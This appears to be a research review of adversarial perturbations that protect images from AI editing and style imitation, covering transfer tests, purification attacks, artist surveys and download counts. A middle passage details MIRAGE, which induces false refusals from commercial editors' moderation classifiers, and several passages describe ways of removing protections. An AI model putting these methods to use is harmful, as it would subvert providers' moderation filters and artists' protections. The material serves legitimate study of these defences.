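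Nasery and colleagues computed perturbations on FLUX.2 Klein-4B using BlurGuard, TDAE and both PhotoGuard attacks, then sent the protected pictures to the three services. The main test used 148 pictures, including 48 photographs of people that were sent with the request "Put this person inside an office". A vision-language model judged whether each edit had failed.

The protections damaged edits on the local FLUX model but had very low success rates on all three services. The services usually returned clean, high-quality pictures, and some of the failures the judge counted were cases where the editor had simply not followed the instruction. TDAE did no better, although it was designed to transfer. The test did not include VETO or DeContext.

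An owner could in principle estimate gradients by sending a service many slightly different pictures and comparing the results. Each edit takes 15 to 30 seconds, so a thousand queries would take between four and eight hours, and such attacks often need several thousand. Nasery and colleagues put the cost at over 50 dollars per picture.

#### Triggering the moderation

Their own method, MIRAGE, needs to fool only a classifier, not the generator. Commercial services check uploaded pictures for prohibited content and refuse to edit those that fail. MIRAGE perturbs an innocent picture so that this check classifies it as prohibited, and the service then refuses every request to edit it.

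The services' moderation models are secret, so MIRAGE uses an ensemble of public substitutes. These include eight networks of the CLIP type, which encode pictures and text in a common space, along with open moderation models. With F_i for network i and 𝒰 for a small set of prohibited examples, the basic objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i\frac{1}{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}\cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\,F_i(u)\big).$$

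In the main experiments, 𝒰 contains five pictures and three text descriptions of sexually explicit content. The optimisation runs for 5,000 PGD steps and applies one random transformation at each step. To save memory, it computes gradients for only some of the networks at a time and estimates the other networks' gradients from their two most recent ones.

With a budget of 16/255, the services refused to edit more than 88% of the pictures. GPT-Image-2 refused nearly all of them, and the other two about 90%. The conventional protections, which act as a rough control, had very low failure rates in the same test, so the services cannot have been refusing many of these requests anyway.

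Further tests on the 48 photographs of people show where the gains came from:

- Larger ensembles worked better. Going from four to six and then eight networks raised the refusal rate, particularly at 8/255, though with diminishing returns.
- Close-up views mattered most on Grok. CLIP networks accept only small pictures, and shrinking a large photograph to fit gives a coarse gradient. Adding full-resolution crops to the loss raised Grok's refusal rate at 8/255 from 17% to 75%.
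- The best semantic target depended on the service. Sexually explicit examples worked better on GPT-Image-2 and Gemini, while Grok refused more pictures when the examples showed graphic violence.
- OpenAI's public moderation tool was a poor guide. Using it to choose the final version of each perturbation lowered the refusal rates on Gemini and Grok.

Most of the perturbations also survived routine processing. Blur, JPEG compression at quality 50 and halving the image size did not weaken them. A square crop around the subject with added contrast and sharpening weakened them most, but GPT-Image-2 still refused 72% of the pictures. The optimisation had included random blur, compression, cropping and resizing, but Nasery and colleagues did not test how much these transformations contributed to transfer.

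#### How far refusals protect an owner

The protection lasts only as long as a service's moderation keeps mistakenly refusing to edit perturbed images. Nasery and colleagues saw the results on Grok change considerably between early and mid-June 2026, apparently because of an unannounced update. They argue that companies will tolerate false alarms because producing a harmful picture hurts them more than refusing a harmless edit. That may be true while such perturbations are rare, but if many people used them, ordinary customers would get refusals too, and the companies would have a reason to retrain their moderation models.

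The false alarm could also harm the image's owner. Social networks check uploads for the same kinds of content, and one might mistake a family photograph for pornography and remove it. The tests covered only image editors, so the size of this risk is unknown.

The most direct way around MIRAGE is to run an open editor on one's own computer, where there is no moderation. VETO and similar methods have the opposite limitation, because they need the editor's weights. An owner could combine the two approaches, and Nasery and colleagues report promising preliminary results from adding a PhotoGuard-style loss to MIRAGE. The owner would still have to guess which open editor the user will run.

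Salman and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the companies that develop image generators, rather than individual users, should provide the protection. A company has access to its own models' weights, so it could compute perturbations on them directly (white-box access) and try to keep later models sensitive to those perturbations. Transfer would then matter much less for that company's models, but image owners would still need protection from models by developers who did not take part.

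## Tests against deliberate removal of the perturbation

Purification is a harder test than the compression a website applies to every upload, because an unauthorised user who suspects a perturbation can look for the operation that removes it best and keep trying until an edit succeeds.

The owner also has to act first, so a perturbation has to withstand removal methods invented after the image is published. These methods improve along with image models in general, and *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) warns that the threat could grow as ordinary image-to-image models advance. A better protection tool can protect the owner's next upload, but copies of the last one remain on other people's computers and in web archives.

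### Regenerating the picture or subtracting the perturbation

Most removal methods regenerate the picture. They partly cover it with random noise and have a generative model reconstruct a plausible original. If y is the noisy picture and σ the strength of the noise, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate original u:

$$p(u\mid y)\ \propto\ p(u)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y-u\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

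The first factor measures how natural u looks according to the model, and the second measures how well u matches the noisy file. The perturbed picture usually matches the file slightly better than the clean one does, but the first factor is higher for the clean picture. Adding more noise weakens the second factor, so the reconstruction loses more of the perturbation but also more of the picture's own detail. If a purified portrait loses so much detail that it no longer resembles the person, it is useless for impersonation.

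The alternative is to predict the perturbation and subtract it. A network h learns from pairs of clean and protected pictures to estimate the perturbation δ in a published file x̃, and the restored picture is x̃ − h(x̃). A perfect prediction would return the original exactly. The network needs examples of a tool's perturbations, but anyone who can download the tool can make them.

### Imitating ten artists from protected work

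In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at their most protective settings. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and generated imitations for ten prompts. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried four ways to get around the protection. Three only process the pictures before fine-tuning, so they would also work with a commercial fine-tuning service.

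Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared pairs of imitations, one made from an artist's protected pictures and the other from the same artist's unprotected pictures. Five people judged each pair for quality and, in a separate study, for style. The success rate is the share of judgments that favoured the imitation from protected work. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked very well.

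The most effective method, which regenerates each picture with a public upscaling model, had a median success rate above 40% for each of the three tools. The average was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. Hönig and colleagues describe their best imitations as indistinguishable, on average, from those made with unprotected art. That slightly overstates the result for this method alone, since people still leaned towards the unprotected version, but such a small preference gives an artist little protection.

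They also picked the best of the four methods for each prompt, according to the human judges, and this combination beat the unprotected baseline for all three tools. The comparison favors the combination because the baseline had only one attempt per prompt. If the judges chose at random, and the same five votes both picked and scored the winner, the best of four would still average 72% of the votes. A forger can pick the best of several results, but could do the same with unprotected pictures.

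Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. When models were fine-tuned with a standard script, people preferred 30% of the imitations from Glaze-protected work to those from unprotected work. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply a rate of at most 10%. The standard script differed from the one behind the original results mainly in software library, model and training settings, none of which an artist controls.

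The protection varied widely between artists. It held up best for those whose style the model imitated badly even from unprotected work, so some of its apparent strength comes from cases with little imitation to prevent. Ten artists are a small sample, and the judges were not artists. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in these tools. They argue that lay people's opinions affect an artist's business because lay people are potential buyers.

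The Mist and Glaze teams had tested their tools against removal and claimed they were robust. Hönig and colleagues found that Mist's test used an outdated, low-resolution purification model, and that a newer one worked much better. For Glaze, changing one component of the removal method was enough to defeat the protection. Each test had covered a particular version of a removal method, but someone trying to remove the perturbation can choose another.

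### Purification before fine-tuning

In the same 2023 study that tested compression and blur, Zhao and colleagues introduced GrIDPure, an extension of DiffPure, an earlier regeneration method that often loses fine detail. GrIDPure makes gentler changes over several rounds and keeps the purified picture much closer to the original than DiffPure does. On AdvDM-protected pictures, the PSNR between the purified and original pictures was 30.6 decibels with GrIDPure and 23.2 with the milder of two DiffPure settings.

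Models fine-tuned on purified faces had an FID of 121.4 when the faces had been protected with AdvDM and 125.5 with Anti-DreamBooth. LoRA fine-tuning on the protected faces without purification gave 424.7 and 439.1, and on clean faces it gave 119.8. If the purification tests also used LoRA, as the compression and blur tests did, purification removed almost all of the protection.

Ordinary blur had already lowered the FID for AdvDM to 119.2, so GrIDPure was no improvement by that measure. GrIDPure did better on the CLIP score, a measure of the quality of the generated pictures, which was 0.85 after GrIDPure, 0.76 after blur and 0.62 after JPEG compression.

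Purification helped less with paintings. For those protected with AdvDM, GrIDPure lowered FID from 251.1 to 203.4, while JPEG lowered it to 210.5. Paintings protected with Glaze had an FID of 195.3 after purification, so Glaze resisted GrIDPure no better than AdvDM did. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that purification suits photographs and modern styles better than oil paintings, because it can remove the texture of the paint along with the perturbation.

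### Removal with a different model

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the remover's model differs from the owner's surrogate. They point out that a perturbation that fails to transfer to another classifier has no effect on that classifier but stays in the picture. When a perturbation fails to transfer to an image generator, however, the generator can output a clean copy, which the user can then edit with any other model, including the surrogate.

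They computed six protections on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255. Two, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint, target inpainting, in which the user marks an area for the model to redraw. Their main purifier, EditorClean, is a transformer editor from the FLUX.1 family that they adapted to reproduce a scene without noise. A second purifier uses a retrained copy of Stable Diffusion's encoder. Neither purifier was trained on protected images.

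The test consisted of 2,100 inpainting tasks. The table gives the PSNR, in decibels, between Stable Diffusion 1.5's edits of the protected pictures and its edits of the originals. Higher values mean less protection remains.

| Protection | Not purified | JPEG | GrIDPure | Retrained encoder | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
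| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| Score distillation | 16.0 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 19.1 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| None | – | 22.2 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 19.6 |

The other rows have to be compared with the last one, because every purifier changes the edit even when there is no perturbation to remove. EditorClean brings three of the six protections within half a decibel of its result for unprotected pictures, but about two decibels of PhotoGuard's effect remain. At a budget of 8/255, EditorClean brings all six to between 19.4 and 19.7 decibels, which leaves no measurable effect from any of them.

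At that smaller budget, plain JPEG compression did better than EditorClean against DiffusionGuard, 20.3 decibels to 19.4. Compressing an image can therefore sometimes defeat its protection more cleanly than a purpose-built remover, even if the user doesn't intend to remove it.

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues attribute EditorClean's lead over GrIDPure partly to model mismatch, saying that GrIDPure relies on the same model family as the editors. The original GrIDPure instead uses a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, a type that these perturbations barely affect. The last row suggests a simpler reason for GrIDPure's low scores, since it changes every picture enough to alter the edit. Removal evidently does not require a very different model, because the retrained encoder is also a close relative of the one under attack and still comes within about 1.2 decibels of its own result for unprotected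 pictures.

The researchers also tested the case where the owner has a transformer surrogate, recomputing PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist on the editor Step1X-Edit. They then purified the pictures with EditorClean before editing them with Step1X-Edit. Purification raised PSNR from 17.7–20.1 dB to 22.6–23.0 dB. They did not try the natural countermeasure, a perturbation computed on EditorClean's own model. Even if that worked, a user could switch to another purifier.

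Purification with EditorClean also made protected pictures usable for fine-tuning again. In tests of textual inversion on three artists' work, CLIP assigned the right genre to 9% of imitations from AdvDM-protected pictures and to 99.7% after purification, the same as for clean pictures. With DreamBooth, purifying PhotoGuard-protected pictures lowered FID from 200.9 to 141.8, compared with 135.7 for clean pictures.

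### LightShed and learned subtraction

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, took the second approach. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed first identifies whether a known tool has altered a picture, then learns the characteristics of the perturbations from publicly available examples and removes them. It detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, and the university reports that it effectively removed the perturbations.

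Detection alone would not necessarily hurt owners who want to deter scraping, because a company that detected the poisoned pictures might discard them. Removal is the greater threat because it lets the company train on the pictures anyway. Testing removal requires training a model on the cleaned pictures and checking whether it learns the right concepts, which the detection rate does not measure.

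The 99.98% figure also applies only to Nightshade. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) also lists Glaze among the perturbations that LightShed can detect and remove. Glaze and Nightshade come from the same team and use nearly the same loss, so success on both would be limited evidence that LightShed works against tools built on other principles. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues describe the patterns that LightShed learns as specific to each protection. A new tool might therefore escape detection until someone generates enough examples with it.

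### Perturbations prepared for purification

An owner can try to prepare for purification as for cropping, by including it in the attack loss. Zhao and colleagues did this with AdvDM, maximising the denoising loss after a simulated run of DiffPure, but the resulting perturbations still failed against DiffPure. Other researchers had found that this kind of preparation makes DiffPure much less effective against attacks on classifiers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that changing a class label is easier than shifting everything a generator learns from a picture.

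Their experiment may understate how much it helps to optimise the perturbation against purification in advance, because the published formula purifies the latent instead of the picture, the same problem as in their EOT test. If the code follows the formula, they optimised the perturbation against a different operation from the one they later tested it on.

Grebe and colleagues provide better evidence, although they did not include purification in the optimisation. They ran GrIDPure on protected pictures from all 300 VetoBench tasks and then edited the results with FLUX.2. The table gives relative edit success after purification, on a scale where 1 again means no protection.

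| Protection and budget | On its own | With BlurGuard | With EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VETO, 4/255 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| VETO, 8/255 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| VETO, 16/255 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| DeContext, 32/255 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

At 8/255, EOT reduced relative success to 0.09 after resizing, but relative success remains at 0.94 after purification with GrIDPure. A perturbation's resistance to ordinary processing is therefore a poor guide to whether it resists deliberate removal. At 16/255, relative success after purification falls to 0.53, even though the optimisation never involved GrIDPure, but the perturbation is plainly visible. DeContext with EOT reaches 0.67 with less visible damage.

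Adding GrIDPure to VETO's optimisation might lower these figures further, but each step would have to backpropagate through the purifier as well as the editor. The resulting perturbation would also need testing against purifiers the owner had not anticipated.

### The Glaze team's replies

The Glaze team has responded to two published attacks. The first was IMPRESS, a 2023 removal method that exploits differences between a protected picture and its reconstruction by an autoencoder. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the original IMPRESS code and found that it had limited effect for artists other than well-known historical ones, whose work the base model had already learned. They also criticised how the success of IMPRESS had been measured.

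Later evidence supports them on IMPRESS. In the inpainting tests of Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, IMPRESS made the edits less like the clean ones for five of the six protections. The objection does not apply to the upscaling method of Hönig and colleagues, which worked about equally well for historical and contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues had also replaced automatic measures with human judgments, partly in response to this criticism.

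The Glaze team's second reply was version 2.1 of the tool, which it made more resistant to the upscaling attack using results that Hönig and colleagues had disclosed before publication. In a note on the paper, the team reports that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists. The team first tested its own implementation of the attack, then added results from the original code, which it acknowledges produces better pictures than its own.

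These tests show progress against a known attack. However, Hönig and colleagues designed the attack before version 2.1 existed, so running their code does not show what an attacker could do after studying the new version. Version 2.0, released after their user study, had already failed against the same methods. An update also cannot protect pictures that artists have already published with an older version.

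### Whether removal stays costly

A protection can be useful even if it can be broken. Salman and colleagues express this idea in the title of their PhotoGuard paper, which refers to raising the cost of malicious editing. Many people who misuse a photograph act on impulse and have little technical skill, and some will give up if the first result is ruined. Grebe and colleagues likewise argue that making unauthorised edits less likely to succeed can help an owner even if some still do.

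The strength of this argument depends on how much work is left for the user once someone else has built a remover. Zhao and colleagues published the code for GrIDPure, which takes about two minutes per picture on one graphics card. They report about ten minutes per picture for Glaze. At those rates, protecting 18 paintings would take the artist three hours of computing time, and removing the protection would take the forger 36 minutes. EditorClean takes about one minute per picture, and its designers say they will release it. The LightShed researchers share their code only on request and for research, which keeps removal somewhat harder for now. Hönig and colleagues, however, needed only tools that were already public when the protections came out.

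To remove a perturbation deliberately, a casual user has to suspect that it is there, find a removal tool and have suitable hardware. But the same user may defeat the protection without noticing, by cropping the picture or editing it with a model unrelated to the surrogate model the owner used to compute the perturbation. Once anyone shares a purified copy, others can use it without removing the perturbation themselves.

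Retrying also weakens partial protection, as it did for DeContext in the five-seed test on unpurified pictures. A protection that only halves the success rate after purification would probably be weakened in the same way, and a user of an open editor can easily make a few more attempts.

The cost argument also leaves out how owners respond to the tools. Hönig and colleagues warn that artists who trust a weak protection may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. A tool that deters only casual misuse could therefore leave those artists more exposed than if they had no tool.

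## User studies and tools in public use

Experiments on models cannot show whether a protection tool changes what artists publish, or how much visible change to their images artists will accept. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from the developers of Glaze.

### The Glaze surveys

Shan and colleagues received survey responses from 1,207 people, of whom 1,156 were artists. Almost all the artists worked professionally, about half of them part-time or freelance, and 62% had five years' experience or less. A second, longer survey went to 151 volunteers from the first.

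A few professional artists shared the survey with their networks, including the Concept Art Association, which had raised over $200,000 to fight AI art. Karla Ortiz, one of the artists who worked with the researchers, is the lead plaintiff in a class action against companies that make image generators. The respondents were therefore probably more worried about AI than artists in general were, and many refused payment. Their answers are better evidence about committed opponents of AI imitation than about the whole profession.

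Over 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of these, 53% expected to reduce or remove the work they had online, or had already done so, and 55% of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers. The warning by Hönig and colleagues about misplaced trust matters most for these artists. The survey asked about their plans but did not follow up on what they did once they had the tool.

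#### How much visible change artists accept

The researchers showed each artist three random pairs of original and perturbed artworks and asked how willing they were to post the perturbed version on their own website. At the standard LPIPS budget of 0.05, more than 92% were willing or very willing. Lowering the budget to 0.03 raised this only to 94.3%, so a few artists seem to object to almost any change.

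At a budget of 0.2, where the perturbation is plainly visible, nearly a third were still willing. Over 80% said they already protected their work with watermarks or low resolution, and for them a visible perturbation replaces one kind of damage with another. This tolerance matters because methods that survive ordinary processing can visibly alter the image. VETO with EOT at 8/255, for example, held up well after resizing but had an LPIPS of 0.19, close to the 0.2 budget. The comparison is rough, because two perturbations with the same LPIPS can look quite different, and people may be less tolerant of marks on a portrait photograph than on a painting.

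Shan and colleagues summarise the 92% as the share of artists who found the perturbations too small to disrupt the value of their art. The question they asked was narrower, since an artist may consider a picture damaged and still post it. One participant wrote that they were willing to sacrifice some image quality for protection.

#### How artists judged the protection

The ratings of over 90% for Glaze's protection come from the same surveys. The researchers prepared imitations of 13 artists under 23 conditions, and at least ten participants judged each case on a five-point scale. Participants rarely called the protection successful when the researchers had not used Glaze, so they were not just approving every case.

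The conditions included scenario.gg, the commercial service on which Liang and Wu also tested Mist. For living artists, Glaze raised the share of "successful" ratings on that service from 6.2% to 92.5%. This result is quantitative, unlike the Mist examples, but a shared encoder could explain both results.

Other conditions simulated an imitator who tries to remove the perturbation. Ratings stayed above 87% when the imitator added noise or JPEG compression before training, and above 85% when the imitator also cleaned up the results with a denoiser or an upscaler. Hönig and colleagues later succeeded using an upscaler, which is compatible with these figures because they applied it at a different stage. They upscaled the paintings before training, whereas Shan and colleagues upscaled the finished imitations, after the model had already learned from the perturbed paintings.

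The choice of judges may also matter. Several of the surveyed artists said they could tell imitations from originals on close inspection but doubted that the public would. An artist's judgment that an imitation has failed is therefore weak evidence that a customer would reject it. This is one reason to value the lay judges in the study by Hönig and colleagues. Grebe and colleagues also used human raters for VETO, but asked them about edited pictures rather than artistic style.

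#### Older work that is already online

Glaze can only protect pictures that an artist has not yet published or can replace. The survey therefore asked artists how many works they had online and how many they expected to add per year. Just over 40% of those with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their existing total each year. An artist who has 100 pictures online and adds 25 protected ones in a year would have 20% of the collection protected. This is slightly below the 25% at which Shan and colleagues had tested Glaze with good results. Most artists would take longer than this one to reach 25%.

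The dilution may matter less for artists whose work has changed. More than 81% of the artists surveyed said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less concerned about someone stealing their old style. An imitator who wants the old style, however, can still train on the unprotected pictures.

### Later studies of artists

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports another survey, mainly about crawlers, the programs that collect pictures and text from websites. Of 169 artists who had apparently taken some action against AI, 71% used Glaze. Others used watermarks or Nightshade, or moved from Instagram to Cara, a platform they expected to protect them better. The 71% shows that Glaze is well known among artists already defending their work, but it is weak evidence of how common the tool is among artists in general.

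Such figures are easier to interpret alongside this survey's results on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to leave alone. Among the 119 artists who had never heard of the file, 75% said they would probably adopt it, yet 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it, so at least half must have given both answers. Some artists are evidently willing to adopt protections that they don't expect to work reliably, perhaps because adopting them takes little effort. Five artists also mentioned a possible legal benefit, such as evidence for a court case.

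The same may be true of Glaze. Its developers disagree with Hönig and colleagues about what artists understand. In a Glaze team note, the developers compare the tool with antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful though imperfect. They argue that most artists know the protection is temporary and will update the software and reprocess their pictures. Hönig and colleagues fear that the tool may give artists a false sense of security. Researchers could settle much of this by asking Glaze users which attacks they know about, whether they have replaced old uploads, and what they would have published without the tool. The surveys described here did not cover these questions.

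### Releases and download counts

Glaze came out as a free program for Windows and Mac in March 2023. Thacker (2023) reported the release of version 1.0 on 28 June, with less visible perturbations and some protection against direct editing of a picture. The developers then found that many artists worked on phones or tablets and few had a powerful graphics card. In August 2023 they launched WebGlaze, which runs the program on rented servers. According to the Glaze website, WebGlaze is free but open only to invited artists who do not use generative AI.

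Nightshade followed on 18 January 2024. The University of Chicago, where the team works, announced in *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024) that people had downloaded the tool 250,000 times within five days. VentureBeat reported that the demand overwhelmed the university's servers.

Glaze 2.0 also appeared in 2024. CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0* describes faster processing and better image quality. But when Hönig and colleagues ran it at its highest setting on one cartoon artist's work, they found the perturbations more visible than before. The high tolerance in the 2023 survey therefore may not carry over to later versions. The Glaze Project released version 2.1 in response to Hönig and colleagues' attack. The latest version listed in its *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* is 2.2 for Windows, which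 adds support for newer graphics cards.

The next table lists reported download counts for Glaze. The first is from Shan and colleagues' paper. The others come from Ben Zhao, who leads the team, and were reported by AFP (on TRT World), VentureBeat, and University of Chicago Magazine (in *Poisoning the machine*).

| Time | Downloads of Glaze |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | over 740,000 |
| Before the release of Nightshade | over 1.6 million |
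| Shortly after the release of Nightshade | 2.2 million |
| 21 months after Glaze's release, about December 2024 | 5 million |
| At the time of the magazine article | almost 7 million |

Downloads averaged about 250,000 a month over the first three months and 240,000 a month over the first 21, so interest did not fade after the initial publicity. All the counts come from the developers, and it is unclear from the reports whether they include updates. If they do, one artist who installed five versions would count five times. The counts also leave out people who use only WebGlaze, which requires no download.

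### From a download to an effect

Download counts show that people wanted protection, but a download can affect a model only if the person runs the program and publishes the result, someone collects that file and trains on it, and the perturbation survives any processing along the way. The developers cannot tell how many pictures people have processed, because the desktop program works offline and sends them no information about those pictures.

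Even knowing the number of poisoned pictures would not show whether Nightshade had corrupted a model, because the number needed depends on how the company trains it. If each of the first 250,000 downloads led to one published picture, spread evenly over a thousand concepts, there would be 250 pictures per concept. That is more than the 100 that were enough to corrupt a concept in the laboratory during a small update of Stable Diffusion XL, but far fewer than the roughly 20,000 that the developers' scaling results imply for a large model's initial training.

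Zhao told visitors to an anime and video game convention that poisoning 500 prompts makes a model useless. The magazine's account of the talk gives no example of a commercial model ruined this way. Outsiders would have difficulty finding one, because companies change their models for many reasons and rarely disclose which pictures they trained on. A new version that draws worse dogs could have been poisoned or just trained differently. If it still draws dogs well, the company might have filtered out the poisoned pictures, never collected them, or collected too few. A convincing field study would need access to the training set, or a company willing to train the same model with and without the suspected pictures.

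Changes in artists' behaviour are easier to observe, but their causes are also hard to identify. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024), a study of artists' online activity, describes Glaze and Nightshade as increasingly common but warns against linking artists' choices to the release of particular tools without a thorough statistical analysis. Uploads could fall after a new image generator appears, or rise after a new version of Glaze, for other reasons.

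#### Attacks on a released tool

Public release produces one kind of field evidence, because people try to break the tool. Several groups tried to break Glaze in its first three months. Shan and colleagues considered two attempts serious: PEZ, an imitation method that needs only one picture, and repeated smoothing of the pixels. They found that Glaze withstood both, and reported no successful attack up to that point. The upscaling attack became public a year later. A few months without a known break is therefore weak evidence of lasting protection, especially since someone who imitates an artist in private has no reason to report a success.

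The Glaze website states that the tool is not a permanent solution, but that screenshots, cropping, resizing, compression, smoothing and added noise do not break it. The main tests in the 2023 paper covered only compression, smoothing and added noise, and the website cites no published field test for the others. Its list of known attacks includes IMPRESS and the upscaler but not LightShed. The University of Cambridge quotes Hanna Foerster, one of LightShed's developers, as warning that artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used for training.

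#### What websites do with uploads

Most evidence that website processing weakens perturbations comes from simulations, such as the JPEG compression and resizing that Grebe and colleagues applied to VETO. In a field test, researchers would upload protected pictures to several sites, download the copies shown to visitors, and run a generator on them. They would have to repeat the test because a site can change its processing at any time.

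A website could also protect pictures for its users, which would spare artists the computation and let the site apply the perturbation after its own compression. WebGlaze spares artists the computation, but they still have to download the protected file and publish it elsewhere. AFP reported that several companies had approached Zhao about using Nightshade, but this doesn't show that any adopted it. More than a thousand websites had joined Kudurru, a network run by the company Spawning that detects attempts to harvest many pictures at once. A site can then block the visitor or send unrelated pictures. Unlike a perturbation, this gives no protection once someone has a copy of the real file.

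### How a 2026 survey rates the evidence

Zhang and colleagues rate each protection by the access to the target that it assumes, the opponents it faced in tests, and the maturity of the evidence. "External" evidence involves people or services outside the researchers' control, and "operational" evidence requires sustained use. These are their ratings for five of the methods:

| Method | Access to target | Opponents in tests | Evidence |
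|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | white-box | static | laboratory |
| DeContext | white-box | static | external |
| BlurGuard | black-box | adaptive | laboratory |
| Glaze | black-box | non-adaptive | external |
| Nightshade | black-box | non-adaptive | application scenario |

"Application scenario" apparently means that the researchers describe a realistic use without testing it outside the laboratory. Glaze has been downloaded millions of times but is not rated operational. Its "non-adaptive" label seems too harsh, because Shan and colleagues did test it against imitators who knew the algorithm, although those tests proved too weak.

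They conclude that most protections have faced only static or weakly adaptive opponents and that evidence beyond controlled benchmarks is scarce. This conclusion covers five kinds of protection, including some against face recognition and automated website access. Their table is more favourable on the first point for the 34 methods that protect pictures from generators with fixed weights, 18 of which are labelled "adaptive". However, the label means only that researchers tried an informed countermeasure, such as purification, whether or not the protection survived it.

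The table fully supports them on the second point. Of the 34 methods, 21 have only laboratory evidence. Another ten are rated "external" only because of human studies, in which volunteers compared pictures chosen by the researchers. That is very different from an unknown generator processing a photograph its owner has published. Of the remaining three methods, two were tested on commercial services, and one had its results scored by a commercial face-recognition service. None of the 34 has evidence from sustained operational use.

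A single test on a commercial service would not show that a protection keeps working, since the operator can change the service at any time, as Nasery and colleagues found with Grok. Zhang and colleagues therefore want evaluations to follow a protection through service updates and over long periods. They also want evaluations to measure how much harder the protection makes unauthorised use, without claiming that it prevents such use completely.
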